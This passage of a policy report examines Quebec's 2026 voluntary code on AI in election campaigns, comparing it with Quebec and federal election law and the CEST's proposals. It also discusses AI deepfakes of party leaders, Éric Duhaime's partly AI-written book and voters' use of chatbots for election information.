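| Sends AI-written text messages that nobody has read | Allowed with a label, subject to the rules on data and targeting | Not allowed | Not allowed |
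| Publishes a realistic fake of a rival to deceive voters, with staff approval | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |

Duhaime's condition is close to the code's labelling rule, which also depends on whether a person has checked the message. His condition is stricter about messages that nobody has read, which the code allows parties to send if they label them. The important difference is in the last row. Supervision alone does not protect voters from deception, because a campaign manager can supervise the making of a lie. Nothing in Duhaime's remarks suggests that he would approve of such a fake, but the PCQ, unlike the other four parties, had not promised under the code to avoid one.

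The other leaders responded to the book with jokes. Milliard and the PQ leader, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, joked about whether Duhaime had also used AI to write his party's platform. Christine Fréchette of the CAQ said she now understood how he had found the time to write a book. QS posted an image of Ghazal with a telescope, searching for the parts that humans had written. The Canadian Press quotes none of them as accusing Duhaime of misleading voters or criticising him for refusing to sign the code.

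The joke was consistent with QS's position, since Ghazal had already objected to generated text. It was less consistent with Milliard's, because the code he had endorsed would not have required a label on a book that its author had revised or approved, even if AI had written most of it. All four parties seemed to agree that letting AI write for you is a little embarrassing, whatever their formal positions.

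### The problem of restraining only yourself

In March 2026, the PQ was ready to accept limits on the use of AI only if Duhaime agreed, according to a *La Presse* headline listed by Régis and colleagues.

A condition like this is common when rivals would all be better off with a rule but each fears being the only one to follow it. Game theorists call the simplest version of this problem the prisoner's dilemma. In the example below, your party and a rival are each deciding whether to use a deceptive AI tactic. The invented scores show how well your party does, counting the votes it wins or loses and the damage to public trust in politics, which hurts every party.

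| | Rival abstains | Rival uses the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Your party abstains | 0 | −3 |
| Your party uses the tactic | +2 | −1 |

Your party scores two points more by using the tactic, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both use it and score −1, although both would have scored 0 by abstaining.

Now suppose a party loses three points in reputation if it breaks a public promise. If both parties sign a code against the tactic, neither gains by using it, and both score 0, one point better than if neither had signed. If only your party signs, the rival still uses the tactic and your party drops to −3, two points worse than if neither had signed. Breaking your promise would then lower your score to −4 because of the lost reputation. A party would score highest, at +2, by staying out while its rival signs, so neither can rely on the other to follow its example. A party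 in this position might offer to sign only if its rival signs too, as the PQ did in March.

By making Duhaime's signature a condition, the PQ implied that it thought a voluntary promise could restrain him, or at least that breaking one would embarrass him. If it had expected him to ignore the code anyway, it would have had no reason to wait for his signature. The code has no judge and no penalties, so signing it would not necessarily stop a party from cheating. In the example, if a party loses only one point for breaking its promise, two parties that sign will both still cheat, and each will end up at −2, one point worse than if neither had signed.

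Signing the code also exposes a party to charges of hypocrisy. When Duhaime, whose party had not signed, admitted that AI had made charts for his campaign, his rivals could laugh at him but could not accuse him of breaking his word. If Fréchette had admitted the same thing, they could have quoted the CAQ's pledge back at her.

How much a party gives up by signing alone depends on how it reads the code. A party that gives up all AI loses a quick way to draft, translate and design, while its rival keeps it. In June 2026, for example, the Conservative Party of Canada, a federal party separate from the PCQ, published an advertisement with AI-generated footage. *Conservatives won't be only political party to use AI* (Le Couteur, 2026) describes people in the advertisement lining up for food and losing their jobs and homes, with the punchline that they are only "technically" hungry, unemployed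 or homeless. Experts told Le Couteur to expect similar advertisements from other parties. The CAQ could not have made one during the Quebec campaign without breaking its pledge.

The sacrifice under the code itself is much smaller. A party could probably publish similar footage without a label if its staff had approved the footage and the party was not trying to pass the scenes off as real. It mainly gives up deceptive messages, manipulation and fake accounts, and takes on some paperwork, such as disclosing foreign suppliers and marking its messages. A party that never intended to deceive anyone loses little by promising not to, whatever its rivals do. The PQ's condition is therefore easier to justify if the PQ thought the code would limit ordinary uses of AI than if it was considering only what the text forbids.

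A party has other reasons to sign without waiting for everyone. Signing may win over voters who care about honesty, and it lets the party criticise a rival's fakes without being asked why it refused to renounce them itself. In a five-party race, a party also benefits when three of its rivals show restraint, even if the fourth does not. CAQ and QS evidently did not think they had to wait for every other party to sign.

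### Why the PQ signed without Duhaime

By 24 August, the PQ had dropped its condition. In his statement, Paradis said that, with a decisive election campaign about to begin, it was essential to maintain public trust in Quebec's institutions. He did not mention Duhaime or explain why the party no longer needed his agreement.

In March, the PQ could hold out alongside the PLQ, which had not endorsed the code either. Once the PLQ was ready to sign, holding out would have left the PQ with only the PCQ, whose absence it had given as its reason for waiting. The Assembly's March motion also made that position harder to defend, since the PQ had still not acted on it five months later.

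The motion may also have made it easier for the PQ to sign. It was addressed to parties represented in the Assembly, and IVADO described the four signatories the same way in August. Once the PQ and the PLQ signed, every party that had won seats in 2022 had done what the Assembly asked. The PQ could therefore sign as part of a complete group, even though that group did not include the PCQ, which was about to win 19 seats.

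Régis likewise described the endorsement by "all four parties" as a shared commitment, and Fallaha credited "Quebec's political parties" as a whole; neither mentioned the PCQ.

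## The case for binding law

A law would have bound the PCQ whether or not Duhaime agreed with it. It would also have eased the PQ's worry about restraining only itself, since every party would have faced the same penalties. Some supporters of binding rules also wanted a code. Régis, one of the code's drafters, had recommended both adopting a code and changing election law, and the public body that argued most fully for legislation also recommended a voluntary code.

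That argument appears in *Les risques éthiques des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle pour l'intégrité électorale* (2026), an opinion by the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie (CEST), which advises the Quebec government on the ethics of science and technology. The CEST adopted the opinion on 20 March 2026, four days before the Assembly's motion on the code, and published it in May. Twelve of the opinion's 21 recommendations concern election integrity, and a voluntary code is only one of them.

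Élections Québec, headed by chief electoral officer Jean-François Blanchet, asked for several binding rules in 2024, before the code existed. The CEST reports that the agency wanted online platforms to keep a register of the paid political advertisements they carry, and the Election Act to be reviewed after every general election. It also wanted to make it an offence to try to influence someone's decision to run for office. Like Quebec's privacy regulator, it thought parties should follow the same privacy rules as other private organisations.

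### The CEST's diagnosis

In the detailed summary of its opinion, the CEST says that political deepfakes currently do more to harden the views of a minority in online echo chambers than to fool the general public. It says deceptive deepfakes are highly likely to appear in coming elections, perhaps at key moments in a campaign. It expects them to cause confusion and add to polarisation, even if they could not directly change a result.

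The CEST also worried that people who constantly hear that AI can fake anything may stop believing genuine recordings. A politician caught on a real recording can call it a fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The CEST thought exaggerated claims about AI made the problem worse.

Its case for regulation does not depend on proof that AI changes votes. Quebec's election rules try to give competing parties similar means of reaching voters. A party that buys fake engagement or runs automated accounts gains extra visibility outside those rules. Even if the party gains no seats as a result, it has deceived people and evaded limits that its rivals respect.

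Some of the harms the CEST describes don't require bad intentions. As parties learn more about voters, they can spend more of their money on small groups that might swing the result and less on informing everyone else. They can do this without breaking the code if each message is true and each recipient has consented to the use of their data. A party that gave up this kind of targeting on its own would probably be at a disadvantage to its rivals. The code is a poor remedy for this problem because most of its promises on responsible use concern deception and manipulation.

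The CEST also pointed out that journalists and researchers lack the data to see much of what happens online. That makes breaches of the code harder to discover.

### What Quebec law required on polling day

Quebec had tightened its election law the year before. Jean-François Roberge, then the minister responsible for democratic institutions, introduced Bill 98 on 3 April 2025, and it became law on 30 May. Most of its provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, in time for the autumn election.

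The Gouvernement du Québec's news release on the bill, *Transparence, lutte contre l'ingérence et participation citoyenne*, announced an offence for election disinformation, including impersonation. According to the CEST, the law covers the misuse of a candidate's identity, image or voice, which could include a deepfake. It also penalises people who knowingly spread false information about voting or the electoral process.

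In both cases, prosecutors must prove that the person meant to influence the result, disrupt the election or undermine public confidence in it. For impersonation, they must also prove that the person meant to deceive. Roberge said the bill targeted people who spread "information that they know to be false", according to the radio station CJME. Requiring proof of intent protects a volunteer who shares a fake recording by mistake. It also allows a party accused of making one to argue, as it can under the code, that it never meant to mislead anyone.

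These offences overlap with the code's promises not to deceive voters or make deceptive deepfakes, but the code covers more. As the CEST describes the offences, they would not include an AI video of an invented riot if it impersonated nobody and contained no false information about the election process. A party that made the video to deceive voters would still break the code.

The law is stricter than the code on personal data. Section 127.23 of Élections Québec's *Election Act* (2026), an official compilation of the rules in force from 1 July, limits parties to information they need for elections, fundraising or related political activities. Parties need "the consent of the person concerned" both to collect the information and to use it. IVADO and CEIMIA present the code's promise on consent as a continuation of existing obligations, but it covers only collection. A party that used AI to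 target a voter with details she had willingly given to receive its newsletter could argue that it had kept the code, but the Act would also require her consent to that use.

The Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator, also enforces these rules under the Act, and each party must make one of its officers responsible for protecting personal information. But section 127.22 of the Act exempts parties from "sections 4, 5, 12, 23 and 27 to 60" of the privacy law that applies to businesses. The CEST notes that parties may keep their databases and add to them from one election to the next, which puts new parties at a disadvantage. Parties do not have to remove people from their mailing lists on request, and Canada's anti-spam law covers only commercial messages.

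Since 2026, parties have also had to report some of the money they spend before a campaign begins. For this election, the period ran from 1 July until the government called the vote. Section 127.26 covers the costs of advertising, surveys and "categorizing and targeting electors" if their purpose is partisan. It does not require parties to list the groups they targeted or the AI tools they used. Parties must file their returns by 4 March 2027, 150 days after polling day.

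Outside groups and individuals must notify Élections Québec before they distribute partisan advertising that costs more than $1,000 in the pre-election period, which for them starts on 1 January. They must also report their spending after the election, according to the Assemblée nationale du Québec. AI makes it easier to produce advertising for less than that amount. But when people use their own equipment, the Act values the work at the lowest market price for an equivalent service, so a video that cost its maker nothing may still count as an expense.

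The code's labelling rule went beyond the law, which did not require parties to label AI content. A party's official agent had to put their title on paid advertising, and the party's website needed an identification notice on its home page. The CEST found no other identification requirement, particularly for unpaid posts online. It also noted that Quebec had no law specifically on AI.

The Act and the code differ most in how someone can investigate a breach. Under the Act, an inspector may enter a party's offices at a reasonable hour, examine its computers and demand relevant documents. Anyone can ask the chief electoral officer for an inquiry, and he must give written reasons if he refuses. These powers would solve much of the code's evidence problem, but they apply only to the Act and its regulations. An inspector could use them to find out whether a party's staff approved an unlabelled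 image only if the law required labels.

The Act provides for a committee that could do some of the work of the code's proposed follow-up group. It consists of the chief electoral officer and three representatives of each authorised party in the National Assembly, and advises on any question relating to the Act other than electoral representation. Because membership depends on holding seats, the PCQ became entitled to places on the committee after the October result, and the CAQ lost its places.

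### What the CEST wanted to change

The table below sets the code and the law in force on polling day beside the CEST's main proposals.

| Subject | The code | Quebec law on polling day | The CEST's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes of candidates | Parties make none that aim to deceive | An offence if prosecutors prove intent | Fast removal by court order |
| False information about voting | Parties do not use AI to deceive voters | An offence if prosecutors prove knowledge and intent | The chief electoral officer can order people to stop spreading it |
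| AI images, audio and video from parties | Label needed only if no human revised or approved them | No label needed | Label needed even after human approval |
| Chatbots | Party chatbots direct users to official election information | No specific rule | All AI systems direct users to a reliable source on voting |
| Voters' data | Consent to collection | Consent to collection and use | Full private-sector rules and limits on sensitive targeting |
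| Record of parties' messages | None | Reports on spending | A digital register of messages and their audiences |

Under the 2025 law, someone who makes a deepfake of a candidate can be punished, but the CEST objected that the deepfake could stay online throughout the campaign. It recommended that a judge be able to order the removal of a deepfake made without the candidate's consent, and that platforms have 24 hours to comply. The CEST did not want Élections Québec to decide these cases, because the agency must remain neutral between candidates.

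**False information about voting.** Here the CEST would let the chief electoral officer order people to stop spreading a false claim within 24 hours, provided he later accounts for how he used the power. The risk to his neutrality is smaller, since the date and place of a vote are facts his office is responsible for.

Rules for political parties cannot bind platforms or the makers of AI systems. A Quebec law from 2001 requires platforms to remove illegal content once they know about it. The CEST wanted the government to add deadlines, penalties and an easy way for users to report such content. It also proposed separate duties for the owners of AI systems, which could extend to websites that distribute open-source image generators.

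The CEST considered general chatbots very unreliable on current affairs and party platforms, but the legal duty it proposed is narrow. When people ask for information they need to vote, an AI system would have to refer them to a reliable source. For questions about policy, the CEST preferred public funding for specialised tools, built with news organisations and other civic groups. It wanted these tools to answer voters' questions about all the parties instead of telling them which party suits them best. Separately, any AI system that contacts voters to inform them, debate with them or collect their data would have to identify itself as AI.

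Parties would have to label all synthetic or significantly altered images, audio and video, in both paid and unpaid messages. The duty would apply during the campaign and the pre-election period. It would remove the code's exception for human approval but, unlike the code, would not cover written text.

Parties would record their online political messages, including automated texts and calls, in a digital register. The register could show how they distributed each message and whom they targeted. Rivals could then compare what a party had promised to different groups. The CEST also expected the register to make it easier to check whether parties were keeping their commitments.

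The CEST proposed ending the parties' privacy exemptions and prohibiting them from using certain traits, such as religion, disability, ethnic identity and sexual orientation, to target messages. The law could also prohibit parties from inferring these traits from other data, which would partly address Boine's concern about people who never consented. Voters would gain the right to see and correct the data a party holds about them, and to refuse automated political messages during a campaign.

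The CEST wanted Élections Québec and the Assembly's ethics commissioner to guide the drafting of a voluntary code. It mentioned the IVADO and CEIMIA text as an existing proposal that parties could adopt for the next election. The CEST's own outline included a promise, missing from that text, that parties would not amplify deceptive content from supporters or anonymous sources. That would cover a party that knowingly shares a stranger's deepfake. The CEST was more cautious about a legal ban on buying engagement. It asked Élections Québec to study deceptive practices first, with consumer protection law as a possible model.

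### Federal law

Ottawa had gone further on deepfakes by the time the Quebec campaign began, but its rules apply only to federal elections. Before it was changed in 2026, the *Canada Elections Act* (2000) already prohibited impersonation "with intent to mislead", an offence that applies both inside and outside Canada. It also prohibited knowingly making or publishing certain false statements to affect an election result.

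Parliament then passed Bill C-25, the *Strong and Free Elections Act* (Government of Canada, 2026), which became law on 18 June 2026. It changes the prohibitions on false or misleading information about elections, sets new requirements for parties' privacy policies and raises the maximum administrative penalties for some violations. Steven MacKinnon, the government's leader in the House of Commons, said in a Government of Canada news release that the legislation was "banning sophisticated deepfakes of electoral actors".

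The ban MacKinnon describes would not cover every misleading use of AI. For example, the federal Conservatives' June advertisement contained no deepfake of an electoral actor if the people in it were invented. A labelling rule like the CEST's would cover such an advertisement because it applies to synthetic scenes as well as faked politicians.

Federal law also already included one of Élections Québec's requests. According to the CEST, platforms have had to keep a register of political advertisements in federal elections since 2019.

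### Satire, speed and foreign accounts

A law against political deepfakes could restrict legitimate speech. A harmless parody and a malicious fake may both use a candidate's face without consent, and a government could use a vague rule to silence critics. Quebec's legislators tried to limit this danger in 2025 by requiring proof of intent, but that requirement also makes it harder to convict people who intended to deceive.

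The CEST would rely on an independent judge to separate satire from impersonation. It proposed that citizens, unions and community groups have to label political deepfakes only when they are not obviously satirical. Parties would have to label obvious satire too. A party could still publish an AI-generated cartoon of a rival as a giant toddler, but it would have to disclose that AI made it, which is a modest burden.

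Removal is harder to justify. A judge who has to act quickly may mistake satire for deception, and if this happens two days before the election, a successful appeal will come too late to restore the satire before people vote. The CEST reduces this risk by limiting its proposal to deepfakes of candidates during the election period. But it does not give the judge a precise test for satire, which a bill would need.

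Legal enforcement can also be too slow to protect people during a 39-day campaign. If a party refuses to hand over documents, the chief electoral officer can ask a judge to intervene, but must normally give five days' notice before the hearing. Prosecution takes longer still. The Legislative Assembly of Manitoba backed its own offences for false statements and impersonation with administrative penalties, which can avoid a full trial but do not by themselves remove the offending video.

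The CEST's 24-hour limit would help with a fake that appears early in the campaign. It would do little about one that appears the night before the vote, especially since the candidate must first find it and obtain an order. Later punishment may still deter a party, which has to face voters and investigators again after the election, but it is less likely to deter an anonymous account.

If that account is abroad, Quebec may never identify its owner, let alone bring them to court. The CEST accepts this and would direct its orders at platforms instead. Such orders could limit the spread of a fake even if its maker is never caught, but they depend on the cooperation of large foreign companies. Meta, for example, blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid a federal law on online news. The CEST still argues that Quebec should use the powers it has, because leaving the matter to the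 platforms would also mean giving up some control over its elections.

None of these difficulties justifies exempting parties. They operate in Quebec, have known officers and keep records that an inspector can demand. The CEST acknowledged that AI labels are easy to remove and that no reliable detection tool existed, but an investigator with access to a party's files would not need one. The case for binding rules is therefore stronger for labels, data and advertising records than for the removal of deepfakes from unknown sources.

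### What the parties promised

Three of the five main parties proposed general rules for AI in their 2026 platforms. According to Hackfest's comparison, the PQ promised a regulatory framework for the public and private sectors. The PLQ also wanted a framework, one that was "flexible" and based on transparency. QS proposed one based on transparency, privacy and copyright. The PCQ proposed ethical governance of AI only within the state, while the CAQ wanted the state to adopt AI faster.

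Hackfest's summary of these promises mentions no specific rule on AI in election campaigns. A general framework might include one, but it could just as easily cover only other uses, such as hiring software or medical tools. On privacy, the PQ promised more money for the Commission d'accès à l'information and a reform of the law on access to information and personal data. The PCQ promised instead to loosen privacy rules for small businesses. As Hackfest describes them, neither party's promises would end the political parties' own exemptions.

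The PQ won the election without a majority, so it needs another party's support to pass a law. Two possible partners, QS and the PLQ, also campaigned for an AI framework. The PQ would have 68 of the 127 votes with QS's nine members, or 99 with the PLQ's 40. The new Assembly was not due to sit until 1 December 2026, so the government could not introduce a bill in the first eight weeks after the election.

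## What happened during the campaign

Catherine Régis, who helped write the code, and Amélie Côté, a colleague at the Université de Montréal, published an article about AI in the campaign in *La Conversation*, the French-language edition of The Conversation. Its title describes AI in the campaign as the work of citizens more than of politicians. According to the summary in Tolerance.ca's *L’IA dans la campagne électorale au Québec*, dated 24 September 2026, AI had become an important factor in politics.

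If Régis and Côté were right, a code for parties could address only part of the problem, because citizens have not agreed to follow it. Their view also suggests that the parties showed some restraint, which reflects well on the code. But "more than" is compatible with plenty of AI use by politicians, and the article came out eleven days before the vote and a week before the story about Éric Duhaime's book.

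### How researchers monitored the campaign

The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Weekly Update 1* (2026), published on 4 September, provides a way to test this view. It is the work of McGill University researchers who had no part in writing the code, and it draws on three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it covered | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from selected accounts | 77,671 posts from 746 accounts on X, Facebook, Bluesky, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, 1 to 29 August | People who were not on the list, and all public comments |
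| A team watching social media | Trends and incidents up to 2 September | Private messages, and AI content that nobody recognised |
| A survey | 407 adult citizens living in Quebec, 28 August to 1 September | Anything that only a small share of voters saw |

The 746 accounts belonged to 346 candidates from the five main parties, 107 media outlets and 293 influencers, a category that included journalists and commentators. The candidate list was well short of complete, since five full slates would have had 635 candidates. The researchers had built it from the parties' websites in mid-August and were still updating it. They left out accounts that candidates used mainly for personal content and had no separate category for the parties' official accounts.

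A language model sorted the posts into 18 topics, one of which was AI. That topic covers posts about AI, so it doesn't identify posts made with AI. The model assigned no topic to 68 percent of August's posts, including thank-you messages and reports from the campaign trail. If a candidate had posted an AI-generated picture of a cheering crowd above the words "thank you", the model would probably have assigned it no topic either.

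The update includes its findings on AI videos in a list of trends to watch. It does not count the videos or estimate how many the parties had made, so the findings can show that something happened but not how common it was.

The survey asked about voters' concerns and opinions, and its margin of error was about 5.4 percentage points. Its sample of 407 was also too small to reveal much about any single piece of content. Quebec has roughly six million voters, so if 130,000 of them had watched a particular video once each, a perfectly representative sample of that size would include only about nine of those viewers.

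Much of parties' use of AI never appears in public posts. Text messages, emails and chatbot replies go to one person at a time, and parties can limit an advertisement to users they select. The Observatory's method was not designed to find these uses, where the code's promises on consent and targeting matter most.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory wrote that "no major incident was identified this week". This is reassuring about the start of the campaign, but the monitoring behind it stopped on 2 September, when almost five-sixths of the 39-day campaign was still to come.

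### The videos of Christine Fréchette

AI-generated videos of party leaders seemed to be gaining popularity from the start of the campaign, and the Media Ecosystem Observatory found that Fréchette, the premier and CAQ leader, was a particular target. Several videos, some realistic and others cartoons, showed her passionately kissing Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. One from a person who hoped to run as an independent candidate had more than 130,000 views. Other videos showed Fréchette kissing other people, presented her as a man, or depicted her as an animal that obeyed orders.

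The kissing videos echoed a conspiracy theory about the trade negotiations between Canada and the United States, which had collapsed on 21 August, six days before the campaign officially began. Howard Lutnick, a member of the US cabinet, accused Carney of manufacturing the situation to stop the PQ from winning. Some online influencers went further and claimed that Carney and Fréchette had plotted the collapse to help the CAQ.

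People also made those accusations without AI. Jérôme Blanchet-Gravel, for example, wrote on Facebook that in other countries the CAQ's "crude maneuver to hold onto power" would already count as an attempted coup. The researchers understood this to be about the trade war. The AI videos expressed the same suspicion in jokes a few seconds long.

The view count suggests that the joke spread widely. By comparison, the researchers considered about 35,000 views significant visibility for a post on X about a supposed conflict of interest behind a poll favourable to Fréchette. But platforms count views differently, one person can watch a video several times, and some viewers may not have been Quebec voters. View counts also don't show whether viewers believed what they saw.

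The person who made the most-watched video had not broken the code, since independents have no way to endorse it.

If one of the signatory parties had made the videos instead, it could have denied intending to deceive voters and said that the kiss was a metaphor for political collusion, not meant literally. That defence would be hard to answer for the cartoon of an obedient animal. A complaint of cyberbullying would be stronger, because the code also prohibits cyberbullying and the complaint would not depend on anyone being fooled.

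The code mentions deception repeatedly but cyberbullying in only one of its twenty paragraphs. However, the first AI trend the researchers flagged in the campaign was mostly about degrading people. They planned to keep following its "gendered dimension" and any part that candidates played in making or spreading the videos.

The code required little of the CAQ as the target. The party had promised to alert platforms to fraudulent content falsely attributed to it, but a video mocking its leader is not necessarily presented as the party's own. The CAQ had also agreed to report disinformation campaigns against it to the authorities. However, several people making similar jokes may not amount to a campaign, and the code gives no criteria for telling the difference.

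Quebec's election law could apply to someone outside the parties, but prosecutors would have to prove intent. They would be more likely to succeed with a realistic video than with a cartoon, but the maker of either could argue that it was satire.

### Citizens, influencers and parties

The Fréchette videos mostly support Régis and Côté. Candidates from the five parties made up 46 percent of the accounts that the researchers tracked, and none belonged to ordinary citizens, so the method should have been better at catching politicians. Yet the only video maker described in the update came from outside the five parties. That person was trying to get on the ballot, however, and so was not clearly either a politician or an ordinary citizen.

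There is also a bias in the other direction, because some AI content is easier to notice. People talk about a video of the premier kissing the prime minister because it is obviously odd. A party's AI-generated poster may look like any other, particularly if a designer has tidied it up, and the code lets the party publish it without a label once somebody has approved it. Citizens may therefore account for more of the AI content that people notice, while parties account for more of the AI use that goes unnoticed. The article's title is much better supported as a claim about the AI content people notice than about the AI use they don't.

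Politicians can also spread content they did not make. From 22 to 29 August, candidates published 561 posts about the trade war, of which 239 were reposts, most often of their leader's posts. The Media Ecosystem Observatory excluded these reposts from its analysis of how candidates framed the issue, to avoid attributing to them statements they had not made. This is sensible for research, but the same standard would be lenient in a campaign. If a signatory party's candidate had reposted one of the Fréchette videos, voters would reasonably have held it against the candidate, even though the party would not have broken its promise on a strict reading of the code.

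Candidates' habit of reposting their leaders also means that they could quickly spread a leader's misleading AI post. The code would help in that case, because a leader who kept the promise not to publish such a post would also prevent the reposts.

Influencers may matter more than either group. In the 2025 federal election, they became the loudest voices in online politics, ahead of traditional media, politicians and parties, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *L'écosystème canadien de l'information durant l'élection fédérale de 2025*. The centre, which houses the Observatory, found no evidence of material covert foreign interference and judged that neither the integrity nor the outcome of the election had been compromised. The federal election had different parties from Quebec's, but many of the same platforms and some of the same voters.

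*The Information Environment on the Eve of the 2026 Quebec Election* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported that 43 percent of Quebecers trusted their political representatives and only 9 percent generally trusted influencers, although people may make exceptions for influencers they like. A false video from a party might therefore persuade more of the people who see it than the same video from a stranger. This is a good reason to want a code for parties even if they produce a small share of the fakes.

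Another reason is that candidates were mainly active on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram and are the most widely used in Quebec. Meta blocks Canadian news outlets from publishing there, so journalists concentrated on other platforms, where candidates were relatively inactive. Lavigne and colleagues described the result as two parallel information ecosystems.

This is a serious weakness for a code that relies on reputation. A journalist who discovers a misleading AI image on a candidate's Facebook page can report it on television or on a news site, but the outlet can't post the story on Facebook, so some of the people who saw the image there will never hear about the story. A rival candidate can still reply on the same platform, but voters may discount a correction that comes from an opponent.

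### Duhaime's book as a test of exposure

The PCQ provided the campaign's clearest example of how a party's use of AI can become public. Three days before the vote, Duhaime acknowledged that the party had used AI in its campaign materials, but only when reporters questioned him about his book, which was not campaign material. Quebecor's outlets had reported on the book the day before.

Duhaime's admission confirms that he used AI, but not the detection program's figure of 62 percent. Such programs make a statistical estimate based on a text's style, and cannot show who had the ideas or whether someone read the result before it was printed. Duhaime said he had supervised the work. The software can't check that claim, but under the code, supervision would decide whether the text needed a label.

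Duhaime's publisher stood by the use of AI, according to a Radio-Canada report quoted in Niquet (2026), *Le livre sur l'autonomie d'Éric Duhaime écrit à 62% par l'IA*, a press review. The book's editor at Libre Média, Blanchet-Gravel, who had written the Facebook post about a coup, told Radio-Canada that wholly human writing was destined to disappear. He went further than Duhaime, who had insisted that the ideas were his own.

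The PCQ had not endorsed the code, so it could not breach it. Even if it had signed, the book probably would not have counted as a party message, because a separate company published it under the names of two politicians. The charts were part of the campaign, but they would have broken the code only if they were meant to mislead voters, for example by exaggerating a tax saving. Nothing in The Canadian Press's report suggests that the party published such a chart.

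The affair ended without a ruling, as any dispute over the code would have, and the campaign was over within days. Earlier, on 2 September, the radio station 107.7 Estrie had broadcast an item on AI in the campaign, with Christian Gagné, another of the code's authors, among the experts. In *Déceler l’intelligence artificielle dans la campagne électorale au Québec*, Plante (2026) introduced the item by noting that the other four parties were promoting the code and Duhaime's Conservatives were not.

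The PCQ's use of AI came to light mainly through curiosity about a book, and the code played no visible part. A journalist could use the same method on a signatory. The CAQ would be the obvious choice, because any AI-written press release from the campaign would break its pledge. But a detector's result would not be enough on its own. If the program wrongly flagged a release written by an employee, the CAQ would have trouble proving that a person wrote it.

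### What can be said about the signatories

There is less evidence about the four signatories. The most useful concerns advertising on Meta, where QS spent more than any other party. It had paid $147,039 since 30 August, according to a *Journal de Montréal* article of 1 October that Niquet quotes. The PCQ came second. Niquet found it peculiar that a left-wing party was giving Meta so much money.

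QS's advertising on Meta is also awkward given Ruba Ghazal's wish for every party to avoid AI for electoral purposes, since Meta uses AI to deliver ads. If that counts as using AI, QS was doing on a large scale what its co-spokesperson thought no party should do. Ghazal presumably had AI-generated content in mind, and QS could fairly answer that no party can reach voters on Facebook without using its systems. But QS would then be conceding that a campaign entirely without AI was not really possible.

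The code allows parties to advertise on Meta, but signatories promised to disclose when they use a foreign AI provider or data broker to design and distribute their advertising. Meta is foreign, uses AI and distributes advertisements. Whether it also designs them depends on the tools a party chooses, and the promise may have been meant for specialised consultants rather than a platform that everyone uses. If the promise covers Meta, each signatory that advertised on Facebook or Instagram should have told voters, perhaps with a line on its website. The follow-up group could quickly settle whether it does.

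A lack of reported breaches would not show that the signatories kept their promises. If outsiders discovered one breach in five, each independently, a party that broke the code three times would have a 51 percent chance of going undetected (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The one-in-five figure is invented, and the true rate surely varies by type of breach. A fake video of a rival would attract attention within hours, but outsiders might never learn that someone had pasted a list of supporters into a chatbot or selected a group of voters using data those voters had not agreed to share.

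The absence of formal complaints would reveal even less, because the code gives parties nobody to complain to. Parties do complain when someone can receive the complaint. Lavigne and colleagues mention that the PQ filed one about possible violations of electoral rules in a by-election in Arthabaska, in central Quebec.

Some promises are better checked by looking for signs that a party kept them. A party that trained its candidates should have the training material and the dates of the sessions. One that adopted provenance marks should have marked files on its website. The absence of such evidence counts against the party, whereas the lack of a known deepfake is only weak evidence in its favour. These are also the promises that a party in a hurry is most likely to neglect, especially one that endorsed the code three days before the campaign began.

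A calm election does not prove that parties behaved well, either. Before the campaign, 63 percent of Quebecers were very or extremely concerned that AI-generated content could manipulate the public, according to Lavigne and colleagues. Three days after the vote, the science news agency Agence Science-Presse concluded in *L’IA et les élections* (2026) that such content had not had the impact people might have feared, and that nobody had yet tied AI misuse to the result of any election. But a party can break its promises without changing any votes, and a false video can do damage even if every party keeps them.

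### The follow-up group and the review

Much of the missing evidence is in the parties' own files. The follow-up group the parties proposed in the code could ask for it, and so could IVADO and CEIMIA, which planned a review after the election. It is unclear whether the group has met or the institutes have finished their review.

Neither the group nor the institutes can force a party to answer, but they can ask questions that a party would be embarrassed not to answer, such as which AI tools its staff used, who approved the images it published, how many candidates took the training, and whether it removed anything because of the code. If a party said only that it had complied, that would add little to what it promised in August.

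The CAQ might give the most informative answers, because of its no-AI pledge and the videos of its leader. It could explain whether its staff managed to work without AI for 39 days, what they counted as AI, and whether it reported any of the videos to a platform or to the authorities. It may also risk less by being frank now that it has lost all its seats, if enough of its campaign staff are still around to ask.

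## What chatbots told Quebec voters

On 8 October 2026, three days after the vote, two researchers from McGill University told a House of Commons committee in Ottawa about false election information in ChatGPT's answers. No party had put it there, and the researchers did not think anyone had meant to mislead voters. The code covers chatbots that parties run themselves, but not commercial ones such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

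### How many people asked

Researchers at McGill produced several figures on how many Quebecers used AI to learn about politics.

| Share | What they had done | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of Quebecers | Used a chatbot, at any time, for information on politics or current affairs | Surveys in July and August | Lavigne and colleagues |
| 37 percent of Quebecers | Received such information from AI summaries in search results | Surveys in July and August | Lavigne and colleagues |
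| One in five Quebecers | Used AI during the campaign to compare parties and candidates | Update of 18 September | Agence Science-Presse |
| About 40 percent of voters | Asked chatbots for election information | Estimate given on 8 October | The Canadian Press |

The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Lavigne and colleagues asked about any past use and warned that a summer survey would understate use during the campaign. The one-in-five figure, which Agence Science-Presse took from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, covers a narrower task and was published 17 days before the campaign ended. Someone who only asked ChatGPT where to vote would count toward the 40 percent but not the one in five.

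Sampling error also affects these figures. With 656 respondents, the summer figure of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If the September survey was as small as the Media Ecosystem Observatory's first weekly survey, which had 407 respondents, the true share behind "one in five" could be anywhere from 16 to 24 percent. The 40 percent figure is harder to assess. Aengus Bridgman, the McGill political scientist who led the study of chatbots during the election, gave it to the committee as an estimate, and the press reports of the hearing do not explain how he arrived at it.

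Even the lowest of these figures is high by recent standards. In Britain's 2024 general election, 13 percent of eligible voters used conversational AI to find information relevant to their choice, according to a study cited in Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox*. That year, only 6 percent of Canadians used chatbots as a news source, according to a Reuters Institute survey quoted by J-Source, a Canadian journalism website.

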